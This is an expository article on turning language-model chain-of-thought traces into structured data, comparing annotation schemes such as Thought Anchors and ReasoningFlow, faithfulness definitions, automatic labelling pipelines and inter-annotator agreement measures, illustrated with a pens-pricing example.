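# Structured Step Annotations and Free-Form Chain of Thought as Data for Studying Model Reasoning

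## What are structured reasoning annotations, and why might they be better data than free-form reasoning?

A structured reasoning annotation divides a piece of reasoning into separate steps and labels each step, links the steps, or does both. Researchers use these annotations to study how a language model gets from a question to an answer. They can also study free-form reasoning, which is the text as the model wrote it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside these models, disagree about which makes better data. The choice affects what they can count, what they can change in an experiment, and what a finding about "the model's reasoning" describes.

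The raw material in both cases is the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. Take the question "Pens cost £2 for 3. What do 12 pens cost?" A model may answer £8 straight away, or it may write its way there:

> 12 pens is 4 groups of 3. 4 × 2 = 8. Wait, check: 12 / 3 = 4, yes. So £8.

One recorded chain of thought for one problem is a reasoning trace, or trace for short.

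Real traces are much longer. Developers now train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to write at length before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used traces that averaged 144 sentences on hard mathematics problems. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes models that verify earlier steps, comment on their own progress and backtrack to try another route. The "Wait, check" in the pens trace is a small example of this. It is hard to tell which of 144 sentences produced an answer, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token depends on all the tokens before it.

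### Faithfulness, plausibility and validity

A trace can be convincing to a reader, logically sound, or an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, and it can have any one of these properties without the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on grounds that played no part in the prediction. They argue that human ratings measure plausibility and cannot detect unfaithfulness, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation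 would not need it. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes, and a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as valid, or logically correct, when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. Validity can often be checked mechanically. For example, a calculator can confirm that 4 × 2 = 8 without any information about the model.

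The pens problem shows that a trace can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model saw this question many times in training and retrieves "£8" from memory. The trace above would then be valid and plausible but unfaithful, because the model would have answered £8 whatever it had written first. Suppose another model writes "12 pens is 3 groups of 4. 3 × 2 = 6. So £6" and relies on those lines. Its trace is invalid (£2 buys three pens, not four) but faithful, and an engineer who wants to fix the model would learn more from it than from the first.

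Not everyone defines faithfulness this way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, calls an explanation faithful only if it is procedurally correct and also reflects the model's decision process. The £6 trace cannot be faithful under that definition. The narrower definition, which requires only that an explanation reflect the decision process, seems better for comparing data because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, researchers need to explain a model's wrong answers as much as its right ones.

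### Four kinds of data

Terms such as "reasoning data" and "structured reasoning" are used for four kinds of material, which differ in who wrote the text and when it was structured.

| Kind of data | The pens problem | Where the text and the structure come from |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trace | "12 pens is 4 groups of 3. 4 × 2 = 8. Wait, check: 12 / 3 = 4, yes. So £8." | The model wrote it with no required layout, and researchers use it as it stands. |
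| Labelled trace | (1) "12 pens is 4 groups of 3": calculation. (2) "4 × 2 = 8": calculation, rests on 1. (3) "Wait, check: 12 / 3 = 4, yes": check of 1. (4) "So £8": answer, rests on 2. | The model wrote the words. An annotator added the cuts, labels and links afterwards. |
| Fixed-format trace | groups = 4; price per group = 2; total = 8 | The model wrote it, in fields that the experimenter had set beforehand. |
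| Reference reasoning | "Twelve is four times three, so twelve pens cost four times £2, which is £8." | A person wrote or approved it as a right way to reach the answer. |

A person or a second language model can annotate a trace, following an annotation scheme, the written rules for where to divide the trace and which labels and links to allow. Annotation happens after the model has finished, so it cannot alter the reasoning, though it may describe it badly. Dividing even the pens trace into steps takes some judgement. "Wait, check: 12 / 3 = 4, yes" could be one step, or it could be an announcement of a check followed by the check itself. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as one unit, while Lee and colleagues split a sentence whose clauses serve different purposes. Linking the steps also takes judgement. The table links "So £8" to step 2 alone because the answer is not calculated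 from the check, but the model might not have settled on £8 without checking. Together, the links form a dependency graph, in which each step is joined to the earlier steps it depends on.

In a fixed-format trace, the format is set before the model reasons, so it can change the reasoning. The pens form, for example, has three fields, none of them for checking. The absence of recorded checks could mean that the model checked but had nowhere to write it down, or that the form gave it no occasion to check. Current examples are more elaborate. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a "structured reasoning block" that experimenters can rewrite before the model gives its final grade or verdict.

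Reference reasoning records what a person thinks is a good solution, not what any model did. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) note in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that human-written explanations may not be faithful explanations of a language model, because several justifications may be equally good or because the model may have relied on a spurious correlation in its training data. Another person might reason that one pen costs two-thirds of a pound and that twelve times two-thirds is eight. Resembling the first solution rather than this one does not make a model's trace more faithful.

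Mixing these up leads to bad inferences. If experts write tidy steps for a thousand problems, researchers have a good way to judge validity but no evidence about how a model solves the problems. If a model fills in a form correctly, that does not show that labels on its free writing would be accurate.

### From human explanations to model traces

Reference reasoning is the oldest of the four kinds. Researchers collected written explanations from people before language models could produce useful ones. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets and sorts their explanations into highlights, free text and structured explanations. Highlights mark the words in the input that justify an answer. Free text is a justification in the annotator's own words. Structured explanations are also in natural language but follow some constraint, such as a required inference rule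 or a chain of separate facts. For example, WorldTree explains each elementary-school science question with about six individual fact sentences, linked by shared words.

Highlights suit tasks where the text contains the answer, but they work badly for other tasks. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, where the right choice is "have fun". The question doesn't state that a meal with friends is usually fun, so highlighting can't supply that step and a person has to write it.

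Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that the expressiveness of free text can also make explanations vague and inconsistent. e-SNLI, a large collection of explanations for whether one sentence follows from another, used a list of 56 templates to identify and discard uninformative explanations. After a round of re-annotation, the explanations still largely followed 28 templates. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest that some tasks have a natural structure, though lazy annotation could also explain the pattern. They recommend that researchers first study how people explain a task and then build in any structure they find.

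Scratchpads moved the intermediate steps into the model's own output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write out their working before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote the sum column by column: 9 and 7 give a 6 with a carry of 1, then 2, 5 and the carried 1 give an 8. To predict what a short computer program would return, it wrote each line in the order it would run, followed by the current value of every variable. These traces had a fixed format, which the researchers designed and the model learned to fill in. Nye and colleagues also saw that they could diagnose common errors by reading the scratchpad, then revise the format. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes scratchpads from chain of thought by their use of memory, describing a scratchpad as a workspace where later steps reuse stored results and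 a chain of thought as a sequence where intermediate values just appear one after another.

The free-form version came a few weeks later, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Instead of training models, Wei, Wang and colleagues placed a few worked examples, each with a question, steps in ordinary sentences and an answer, before a new question. Large models then answered the new question in the same way. People had written the examples, so these early free-form traces partly imitated human-written reference reasoning.

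Wei and colleagues preferred the name "chain of thought" to "explanation" partly because explanations typically come after an answer. Of the text a model writes, only what comes before the answer can affect it, so Siegel and colleagues treat this order as a minimum condition for asking whether the written reasoning caused the prediction. Meeting that condition does not show that the reasoning was the cause. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but conceded that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

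### Three claims that evidence can test

Structured annotations suit the usual approach in interpretability research, which is to break a model into smaller parts and analyse them separately. Bogdan and colleagues apply this approach to traces and argue for using the sentence as the unit, because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning steps. Once a trace is divided into units, a researcher can edit one and see how the answer changes, count how often a model checks its work, or compare two models using the same units. Suppose an experimenter wants to change the number of groups in the pens example from 4 to 5. The fixed-format trace requires changing only one field. In the free-form trace, the number 4 appears in "4 groups", "4 × 2" and "12 / 3 = 4", so changing only the first would make it contradict the other two.

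A dependency graph links each step to the steps it relies on, so it shows whether a faulty step fed into the answer. A plain list of steps lacks these links. Lee and colleagues point out that a grader who goes through a trace step by step may flag an error that the model caught and corrected a few lines later. Nwadike and colleagues also favour structured intermediate results over free-form rationales, because people or programs can compare and verify them.

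If this is right, independent annotators should mostly agree on where to divide a trace and how to label each unit, researchers should be able to predict the effects of editing single units, and the labels should correspond to some measurable difference inside the model. Disagreement among annotators would count against it, as would labels that don't help researchers predict anything they couldn't predict from the raw text. Dividing a trace neatly is not enough, since the model's computation may have no division in those places.

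The opposing view is that researchers want to understand the free text that reasoning models write in ordinary use, and that structure either distorts this text or discards part of it. On this view, researchers who study how a model fills in three fields still have to show that their findings apply to free text. Siegel and colleagues chose to study free text because it lets a model be as expressive as the case requires and mention background knowledge that isn't in the input. Earlier annotation practice offers some support for this view. Before reasoning models, researchers commonly viewed traces as graphs of logical entailment, with each step, such as "4 × 2 = 8", tied to its premises. Lee and colleagues observe that such graphs have no room for planning or for verification (such as "Wait, check"), which make up a good part of what reasoning models now write.

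A stronger objection is that a form can limit the length of a trace. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far, and they conclude that researchers must not restrict a trace to a fixed number of steps. The pens form does restrict it, because it has no place for a fourth quantity. The fixed number causes this problem, and a form can have a strict layout without it. The program traces of Nye and colleagues had a strict layout and grew with the number of lines that the program executed.

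Requiring a model to reason in a fixed format can distort its reasoning. Evidence of distortion would be a change in the model's answers, its errors or its reliance on its own text when the format is imposed. Labels added to an existing trace can't distort the reasoning, but they can lose information, which would show up as something that a reader of the full trace can find and an analysis of the labels misses. This loss is less serious than distortion because the original text is still available.

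Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Their reason applies to text in any layout, so they would say that both camps are arguing about the wrong thing. A language model spreads its computation over many components that work in parallel, but a written chain is a single sequence, so it captures at best one of several routes to the answer. Adding labels or fields to the text does not recover the others. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a similar point about medical checklists, which can verify what a model stated but not why it stated it. Likewise, three correct fields in the pens form confirm the arithmetic but do not show whether the model used it.

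On this view, a causal check is missing. Barez and colleagues propose that an assertion in the trace was irrelevant if an experimenter can replace it with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer. They do not claim that passing this test is enough. A chain in which every step affects the answer may still leave out other things that affected it. They also have some evidence that the warning is needed. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

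Barez and colleagues themselves give a reasonable reply. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data and then explain it from textbook medicine, and the explanation would still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. This is a good reason to keep such explanations in clinics, but they don't help a researcher who wants to know how the model arrived at the diagnosis. Nwadike and colleagues' reply fits research better because they treat imperfect faithfulness as something to measure and improve, rather than a reason to give up on traces.

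If some feature of the text, such as a particular label or layout, reliably predicted which steps pass a causal check, researchers would have much less need to run the check. They could judge faithfulness from the text alone, at least for the models and tasks where they had confirmed the pattern. Without such a feature, they have to intervene each time, which requires dividing the trace into units. To replace an assertion with its opposite, an experimenter must first decide where the assertion begins and ends, and free-form traces don't mark those boundaries.

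## How is a free-form trace turned into structured data?

To structure a free-form trace, annotators have to decide where each step begins and ends, then label the steps and link them. Each operation uses the output of the one before, so a badly placed boundary can lead to a wrong label, and a wrong label to a wrong link. Many studies don't need all three operations. Lee and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to separate reasoning from comments about the reasoning needs labels but no links.

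### Cutting the trace into steps

Cutting divides continuous text into an ordered list of passages. The easiest place to cut is at a line break, because a program can find it without interpreting the text. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, cut traces this way in a system that stops a model once it appears to have solved the problem. They acknowledge that the method depends on how the model lays out its text. A model that puts every equation on a new line will seem to take more steps than one that writes in paragraphs, even if the two do the same work. The pens trace has no line breaks, so it would count as a single step.

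Bogdan and colleagues cut only between sentences, so they would leave "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" whole, while Lee and colleagues divide it into a calculation and a plan. Lee and colleagues' instructions for splitting a sentence cover four cases: a plan followed by its execution, a known fact followed by an inference from it, a result followed by the model's opinion of it, and an assumption followed by its consequence. In each case, a comma, colon or similar mark must separate the parts.

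These rules make the number of steps depend on word order. Annotators split "Since a pound is 100 pence, £2 is 200 pence" into two steps because the premise comes first, but they keep "£2 is 200 pence, since a pound is 100 pence" whole because they do not split a sentence whose premise follows its conclusion. This is probably because links in this scheme only run forwards, so a premise that came second could not link to its conclusion. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but a model that tends to put premises first will get more steps for the same argument.

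Splitting a trace into sentences keeps all the words but doesn't record which sentences belong together. For example, five sentences that carry out one long multiplication become five separate list items. Splitting the trace into paragraphs has the opposite problem, because every later operation has to treat a whole paragraph as one unit.

### Labelling each step

Labelling assigns each step a label from a fixed set. The result depends partly on how much of the trace the annotator sees. For example, "12 / 3 = 4" looks like a calculation on its own, and the annotator needs the preceding words to tell that it is a check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, had the language model GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or other without showing it the surrounding steps. Bogdan and colleagues and Lee and colleagues gave their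 LLM annotators the entire trace.

In the Thought Anchors scheme, a label describes what a sentence contributes to solving the problem. Bogdan and colleagues adapted the eight labels from earlier work on reasoning models and used GPT-4o to assign them. The examples here use the pens problem.

| Function | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Reads or rephrases the problem | "I need the price of 12 pens." |
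| Plan generation | States or chooses a plan | "I'll count the groups of 3 first." |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail of the problem without computing | "The price is £2 for 3." |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates something towards the answer | "4 × 2 = 8." |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks | "Wait, I may have misread the price." |
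| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises intermediate results | "So that's 4 groups at £2 each." |
| Self checking | Verifies an earlier step | "Let me verify: 12 / 3 = 4. Correct." |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "The answer is £8." |

In the 20 traces, active computation was the most common function, at 32.7% of sentences, followed by fact retrieval (20.1%), plan generation (15.5%) and uncertainty management (14.0%). Final answers made up 0.7%. GPT-4o could give a sentence several labels, or the label "unknown", but the analysis places each sentence in one category, so a sentence that both expresses a doubt and redoes a calculation counts toward only one function.

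ReasoningFlow has eight labels for what the model writes and a ninth, Context, for what the user supplies.

| Label | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Gives the problem, or other text from the user | "Pens cost £2 for 3." |
| Planning | Says what to do next | "Let me count the groups." |
| Fact | Supplies outside knowledge | "A pound is 100 pence." |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier steps | "4 × 2 = 8." |
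| Restatement | Repeats the problem or an earlier step | "As before, there are 4 groups." |
| Assumption | Supposes something that may not be true | "Suppose the shop sells single pens." |
| Example | Gives an instance of a general idea | "Take 6 pens, for instance." |
| Reflection | Gives an opinion of earlier steps | "That seems right." |
| Conclusion | Asserts an answer to the question | "So £8." |

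Lee and colleagues treat Reasoning, Planning and Reflection as the core labels, and Fact, Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion as special cases of Reasoning. Several of their rules help annotators tell these labels apart. A Fact must be new to the trace and must not use a value from an earlier step. "£2 is 200 pence" is therefore Reasoning, because it uses the price in the question. To test for a Reflection, the annotator asks whether the argument would still be complete without the step. The Assumption label matters most for finding errors. In a proof by contradiction, a model derives false statements on purpose, and a grader who ignored the assumption behind them would mark them all wrong.

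Thought Anchors and ReasoningFlow use similar words for different things. If "The price is £2 for 3" appears in the middle of a trace, Thought Anchors labels it fact retrieval, a category that includes details of the problem. ReasoningFlow labels it a Restatement, so a researcher could not compare the share of "facts" across the two schemes.

Labels also omit the content of a step, so "4 × 2 = 8" and "4 × 2 = 9" get the same label under either scheme. Lee and colleagues therefore had a language model judge in a separate pass whether each Reasoning step was correct.

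### Linking the steps

Linking turns the labelled steps into a dependency graph. The annotator needs a rule for how many earlier steps to include, since a late step could in some sense depend on everything before it. Lee and colleagues ask for a minimal complete set, which contains enough earlier steps to judge whether the current one is correct, and no unnecessary ones. The resulting graphs are sparse, averaging 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links per step.

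They divide the links into four groups with 14 labels in all:

- Reason links show where a step's content comes from. *Infer* joins a premise to what follows from it, *execute* joins a plan to the step that carries it out, and *restate* joins a statement to its repetition. *Elaborate-fact* joins a general fact to a more specific one, and *exemplify* joins an idea to an example of it.
- Plan links show why the model turned to a new plan. *Proceed* runs from whatever prompted the plan, *verify* from a step to a plan to check it, *decompose* from a broad plan to a narrower one, and *backtrack* from a plan to its alternative.
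- Reflect links join a step to the model's opinion of it, which is *positive*, *negative* or *uncertain*.
- Validate links compare claims that may be far apart. *Support* joins a claim to a later step that reaches the same claim independently, and *attack* joins a claim to a step that contradicts or corrects it.

A step can have several incoming links, and links can cross. Linguists who map the structure of articles and essays often use trees without crossings, but Lee and colleagues would have had to delete about 42.6% of their links to do the same.

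The main results in Thought Anchors use links that Bogdan and colleagues measured by experiment, but they also had GPT-4o list the earlier sentences that each sentence uses. Their instructions were looser than those for ReasoningFlow. They told GPT-4o to be conservative but as comprehensive as possible, to include indirect as well as direct dependencies, and to make sure that a path led from the earlier sentences to the final answer. The last instruction is a problem for research on faithfulness, because an annotator who follows it will connect a model's answer to its working even when the two are unrelated. ReasoningFlow allows the annotator to give a step no incoming links.

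A text-based link records that one step depends on another but not how strongly. The ReasoningFlow rules also deliberately leave out some information. If a model states a value, repeats it forty steps later and then uses it, the annotator links the use to the original statement and ignores the repetition. This keeps the graph small, but a researcher who deletes the original statement to see whether the answer changes may find no effect, because the model can still use the repetition.

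### The pens trace under both schemes

Neither paper annotates the pens trace, so the table below is one interpretation of their rules. Under the rules in Thought Anchors, the words from "Wait" to "yes" form one sentence and get one label.

| Text | Thought Anchors | ReasoningFlow |
|---|---|---|
| "Pens cost £2 for 3. What do 12 pens cost?" | No label | C: Context |
| "12 pens is 4 groups of 3." | 1: active computation | 1: Reasoning; *infer* from C |
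| "4 × 2 = 8." | 2: active computation; uses 1 | 2: Reasoning; *infer* from C and 1 |
| "Wait, check:" | 3: self checking; uses 1 | 3: Planning; *verify* from 1 |
| "12 / 3 = 4," | Part of 3 | 4: Reasoning; *execute* from 3, *infer* from C, *support* from 1 |
| "yes." | Part of 3 | 5: Reflection; *positive* from 4 |
| "So £8." | 4: final answer emission; uses 1 and 2 | 6: Conclusion; *infer* from 2 |

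Thought Anchors gives four steps and four links, while ReasoningFlow gives six steps and nine links, mostly because it splits the check into separate steps. A researcher counting calculations would find three under ReasoningFlow but only two under Thought Anchors, which labels the division inside the check as self checking. Lee and colleagues prefer to separate the parts because a grader can judge whether "12 / 3 = 4" is correct but cannot judge "Wait, check" that way.

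Thought Anchors makes it easier to measure how much of a trace consists of checking, since its labels directly identify one sentence in four as a check. ReasoningFlow has no step label for checking, so the researcher has to find the *verify* link into step 3 and follow the *execute* link out of it. The count therefore depends on the accuracy of the links.

Annotators could disagree about even this short trace. "12 pens is 4 groups of 3" could be problem setup, since it rephrases the question. "4 × 2 = 8" could be a Conclusion, because the model first reaches its answer there. The link from that step to "So £8" would then be *support* instead of *infer*.

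### ReasoningFlow's automatic pipeline

Lee and colleagues annotated 31 traces by hand, then built a pipeline to annotate 1,260 more, which contain about 248,000 steps. The traces came from five models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and debate topics.

A program first splits each trace into paragraphs, because language models sometimes altered the text or returned passages of more than 10,000 characters when they had to split a whole trace at once. A language model then splits the paragraphs into steps. Next, a model labels all the steps together, using any label except Conclusion. Lee and colleagues added a further pass to pick out the conclusions because the model sometimes found none.

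To label the links, the pipeline queries a model once for each step and offers only the link labels that fit that type of step. For example, only a Reflection can receive a *positive* link. This restriction reduces confusion, but a wrong step label can also lead to a wrong link. If the model has mislabelled "yes" as Reasoning, it can no longer choose the correct *positive* link.

To test the pipeline, Lee and colleagues compared the output of several language models with the human annotations. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels or links that match the human ones) and recall (the share of the human ones that the model found). A perfect match scores 1. Depending on the model, scores ranged from 0.792 to 0.865 for step labels and from 0.425 to 0.646 for links, so the choice of model mattered more for links. If precision and recall were equal at the best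 link score, about a third of the model's links would be missing from the human graph, and the model would have missed about a third of the human links.

These figures probably overstate the pipeline's accuracy somewhat. The models received the human cuts, so the scores exclude cutting errors. The annotators also revised the guidelines and prompt examples after comparing their annotations of the same 31 traces, so the test was not fully independent of the instructions. The stronger link annotator, a Pro version of Google's Gemini, failed repeatedly on 289 of the 1,260 traces. For those, Lee and colleagues used only the smaller Flash version, which had scored 0.583 on links.

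In a second test, one person corrected the labels and links in 30 of the automatically annotated traces without changing the cuts. Against the corrected versions, the pipeline scored 0.909 for step labels and 0.869 for links. Correcting a draft can inflate agreement because everything the reviewer leaves alone counts as a match. Suppose that 20 steps in 100 could reasonably be either Planning or Reasoning, and the other 80 are clear. A person who labels them from scratch might match the model on all the clear steps and half the doubtful ones, for 90% agreement. A reviewer who sees the model's labels may accept all 20 as reasonable, which would raise agreement to 100% without any improvement in the model.

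Missing links are also harder to notice than wrong ones. One of the five models, QwQ-32B, wrote an average of 456 steps for each competition problem, which allows more than 100,000 possible links. A reviewer can check every link in the draft but is unlikely to check every unlinked pair of steps. This is consistent with scores rising much more for links than for step labels, although the two tests used different traces, so the draft may not explain the whole gap. Lee and colleagues describe the second test as a measure of acceptability and expect annotation from scratch to give lower scores. For a study that needs the graph a person would have drawn, the lower scores are the relevant ones.

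Link errors matter most when a finding depends on a path through the graph. Lee and colleagues use such paths to test whether a wrong step contributed to the final answer. One missing link can break a path and make a step look unused, so poor recall would exaggerate the share of harmless errors. They inspected 30 wrong steps that appeared unused and judged that a missing link was the cause in only 10% of cases, which suggests that the exaggeration is small. When they re-annotated DeepSeek-R1's competition traces with GPT-5.1, the share of wrong steps with no path to an answer barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, which they attribute partly to links that GPT-5.1 missed.

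### Coarser schemes and labels proposed by a model

Other schemes, several of which Lee and colleagues compare, avoid many of these decisions by working with paragraphs. DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology divides a trace into four stages: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, rechecking it or trying alternatives, and deciding on an answer. LCoT2Tree and ReJump arrange paragraphs in a tree, with a new branch wherever the model verifies or backtracks. These trees suit puzzles in which a model tries and abandons many routes, such as combining four numbers to make 24. PARC, which was not designed for the long traces of reasoning models, links steps only to their premises.

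Schemes that label whole paragraphs can miss a check that takes up half a sentence. Lee and colleagues counted 19.1 checks of an intermediate step per trace and 6.1 checks of a complete answer. The exact figures are uncertain because they rely on the team's own automatic links, but the gap is wide enough to make paragraphs a poor unit for studying how models catch mistakes.

A language model can also propose the list of labels. Belkhiter and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to identify the types of step in 100 traces, then merged overlapping types by hand into 13, including definition recall, exploration and verification. This method can find categories that a researcher would not have thought of, but it also builds one model's way of describing reasoning into the data. GPT-4o-mini then assigned the labels. Belkhiter and colleagues compared them with other models' labels, but no person checked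 them.

A small, fast classifier trained on those labels sorts steps into constructive (restating the problem or recalling a definition), evaluative (verifying or concluding) and other. As a trace grows, the system tracks the constructive steps as a share of all constructive and evaluative steps so far. For example, six constructive and two evaluative steps give a share of 0.75. If the share stays below a chosen threshold for five steps in a row, the system stops the model and asks for its answer. On standard benchmarks, this reduced token use by 20–50% at similar accuracy. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 4–14%.

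The classifier's F1 scores, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, show that it can predict GPT-4o-mini's labels from the text. Belkhiter and colleagues take the scores as a sign that the step types are distinct, but a classifier could also learn arbitrary categories if GPT-4o-mini applied them consistently. The token savings are better evidence, because they show that the labels carry information about when a model has finished. Some of that information may just be the step's position in the trace, since models tend to restate a problem at the start and conclude at the end.

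### Finding behaviours without predefined labels

Zhang and colleagues object to starting from a list of reasoning behaviours. They argue that these behaviours overlap and are hard to annotate at scale, so studies that depend on labels keep studying a few familiar ones. They instead looked for patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

They ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 500 mathematics problems, cut its traces at line breaks and recorded one activation for each step. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a set of directions (2,048 in this case) and rebuilds each activation by combining a few of them. Training minimises

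‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and z lists how much of each direction the network used. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second counts the directions in use, and λ sets how heavily that count weighs. The network therefore does best with directions that recur across many steps, and it needs no labels to find them.

Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-5's labels to work out what the directions represented. They found the directions that were active on reflection steps but not on backtracking, and averaged these into one. They strengthened or weakened that direction at the end of each step while the model solved problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The model normally wrote 90.5 reflection steps. Suppressing the direction reduced this to as few as 58.6, and amplifying it raised the number to as many as 166.9. On GPQA-Diamond,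 a set of science questions, suppressing the same direction reduced the number of reflection steps from 53.2 to 45.4, and amplifying it raised the number to 62.8.

Zhang and colleagues found one behaviour, which they call confidence, without labelled steps, by searching for directions that made the model's next-token predictions less spread out. Steering with the best of these directions cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem in 30. This comes closer to discovery without labels, but they still chose in advance what to search for.

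The steering results are good evidence that these directions affect how often a model writes reflective text, but weaker evidence that they represent reflection as a way of reasoning. The intervention acts on the last layer, just before the model chooses the next token, at the point where a new step begins. Much of the effect could therefore come from making the model more or less likely to open a step with "Wait", with the rest of the step following from that word.

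## Do annotators agree on the labels?

People who label the same trace by the same written rules often agree on most steps, though agreement varies widely between studies. A language model used as an annotator may not match their labels. Any count based on a labelled trace depends on these judgements. If one annotator labels "12 / 3 = 4" a check and another labels it a calculation, they will report different amounts of checking for the same model.

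### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of steps to which both annotators gave the same label. It can be high even if neither annotator read the trace. If two annotators each mark a random 5% of steps as "checking", they will agree on about 90% of steps, almost always because neither marked the step.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value.

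For example, suppose two annotators label 100 steps like this:

| | B: checking | B: not checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: checking | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not checking | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 steps, so raw agreement is 80%. By chance, they would both choose "checking" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of steps and both choose "not checking" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a total of 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The low value reflects real disagreement about "checking", since both annotators chose that label for only 10 of the 30 steps where at least one did.

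Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from the pooled labels of all the annotators, while kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies. This makes almost no difference in the example, where alpha is 0.378. Researchers choose alpha mainly because it allows more than two annotators, missing labels and partial credit for near misses.

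Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of steps that received one of them. In the example q is 0.2, so chance agreement is 32% and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.71. AC1 and kappa differ most when one label dominates, because estimated chance agreement is then high for kappa and low for AC1. The AC1 estimate is low because it is based on the assumption that annotators guess only on difficult steps. AC1 is reasonable for estimating how often a typical step would get the same label twice. Kappa is more useful for a study of checking, because much of the AC1 score comes from 70 steps that neither annotator labeled as a check.

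### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

Several studies of model-written traces report agreement, but they label different things. Lee and colleagues tested the step and link labels of ReasoningFlow. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) sorted steps into 15 kinds of reasoning, such as retrieval, comparison and self-verification. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang et al., 2026) labelled operations such as recall and deduction in mathematical traces. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) counted how often a model backtracks. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2026) gave each trace a single label for its style of reasoning, such as formal or everyday.

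| Study | What the annotators labelled | Who annotated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 1,657 steps, 8 labels | Four authors, two per trace | Alpha 0.885 |
| Lee and colleagues | 122,630 pairs of steps, 14 link labels or "no link" | The same four authors | Alpha 0.919 |
| Wang and colleagues | 775 steps, one or two of 15 labels each | Two PhD students | Identical labels: 51.3%, kappa 0.508. One set contains the other: 83.4%, kappa 0.832 |
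| Jeong and colleagues | 84 passages, 8 labels | Seven people, three of them authors; three per passage | Fleiss' kappa (a version for several annotators) 0.666 |
| Jeong and colleagues | The same 84 passages | GPT-5 against the human majority | 76.2%, kappa 0.715 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Backtracking steps in each of 20 traces | Two people | Rank correlation 0.91 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Backtracking steps in each of 60 traces | Gemini 2.5 Flash against people | Rank correlation 0.717. Exact count: kappa 0.234. Any backtracking: kappa 0.712 |
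| Ozeki and colleagues | 34 whole traces from a reasoning model, 4 labels | Two annotators | Kappa 0.29, or 0.48 after regrouping |
| Ozeki and colleagues | 34 whole traces from a non-reasoning model, 4 labels | Two annotators | Kappa 0.15, or 0.19 after regrouping |

ReasoningFlow has the highest agreement figures, but its scheme isn't necessarily the clearest. Its annotators had designed it, so they knew what each label was for. One of them had also cut the traces into steps beforehand, so they could not disagree about boundaries. The annotators did work separately, and Lee and colleagues calculated agreement before anyone discussed the differences. The traces all came from one model working on mathematics, physics and chemistry, so the figures do not cover the debate topics that Lee and colleagues later annotated automatically.

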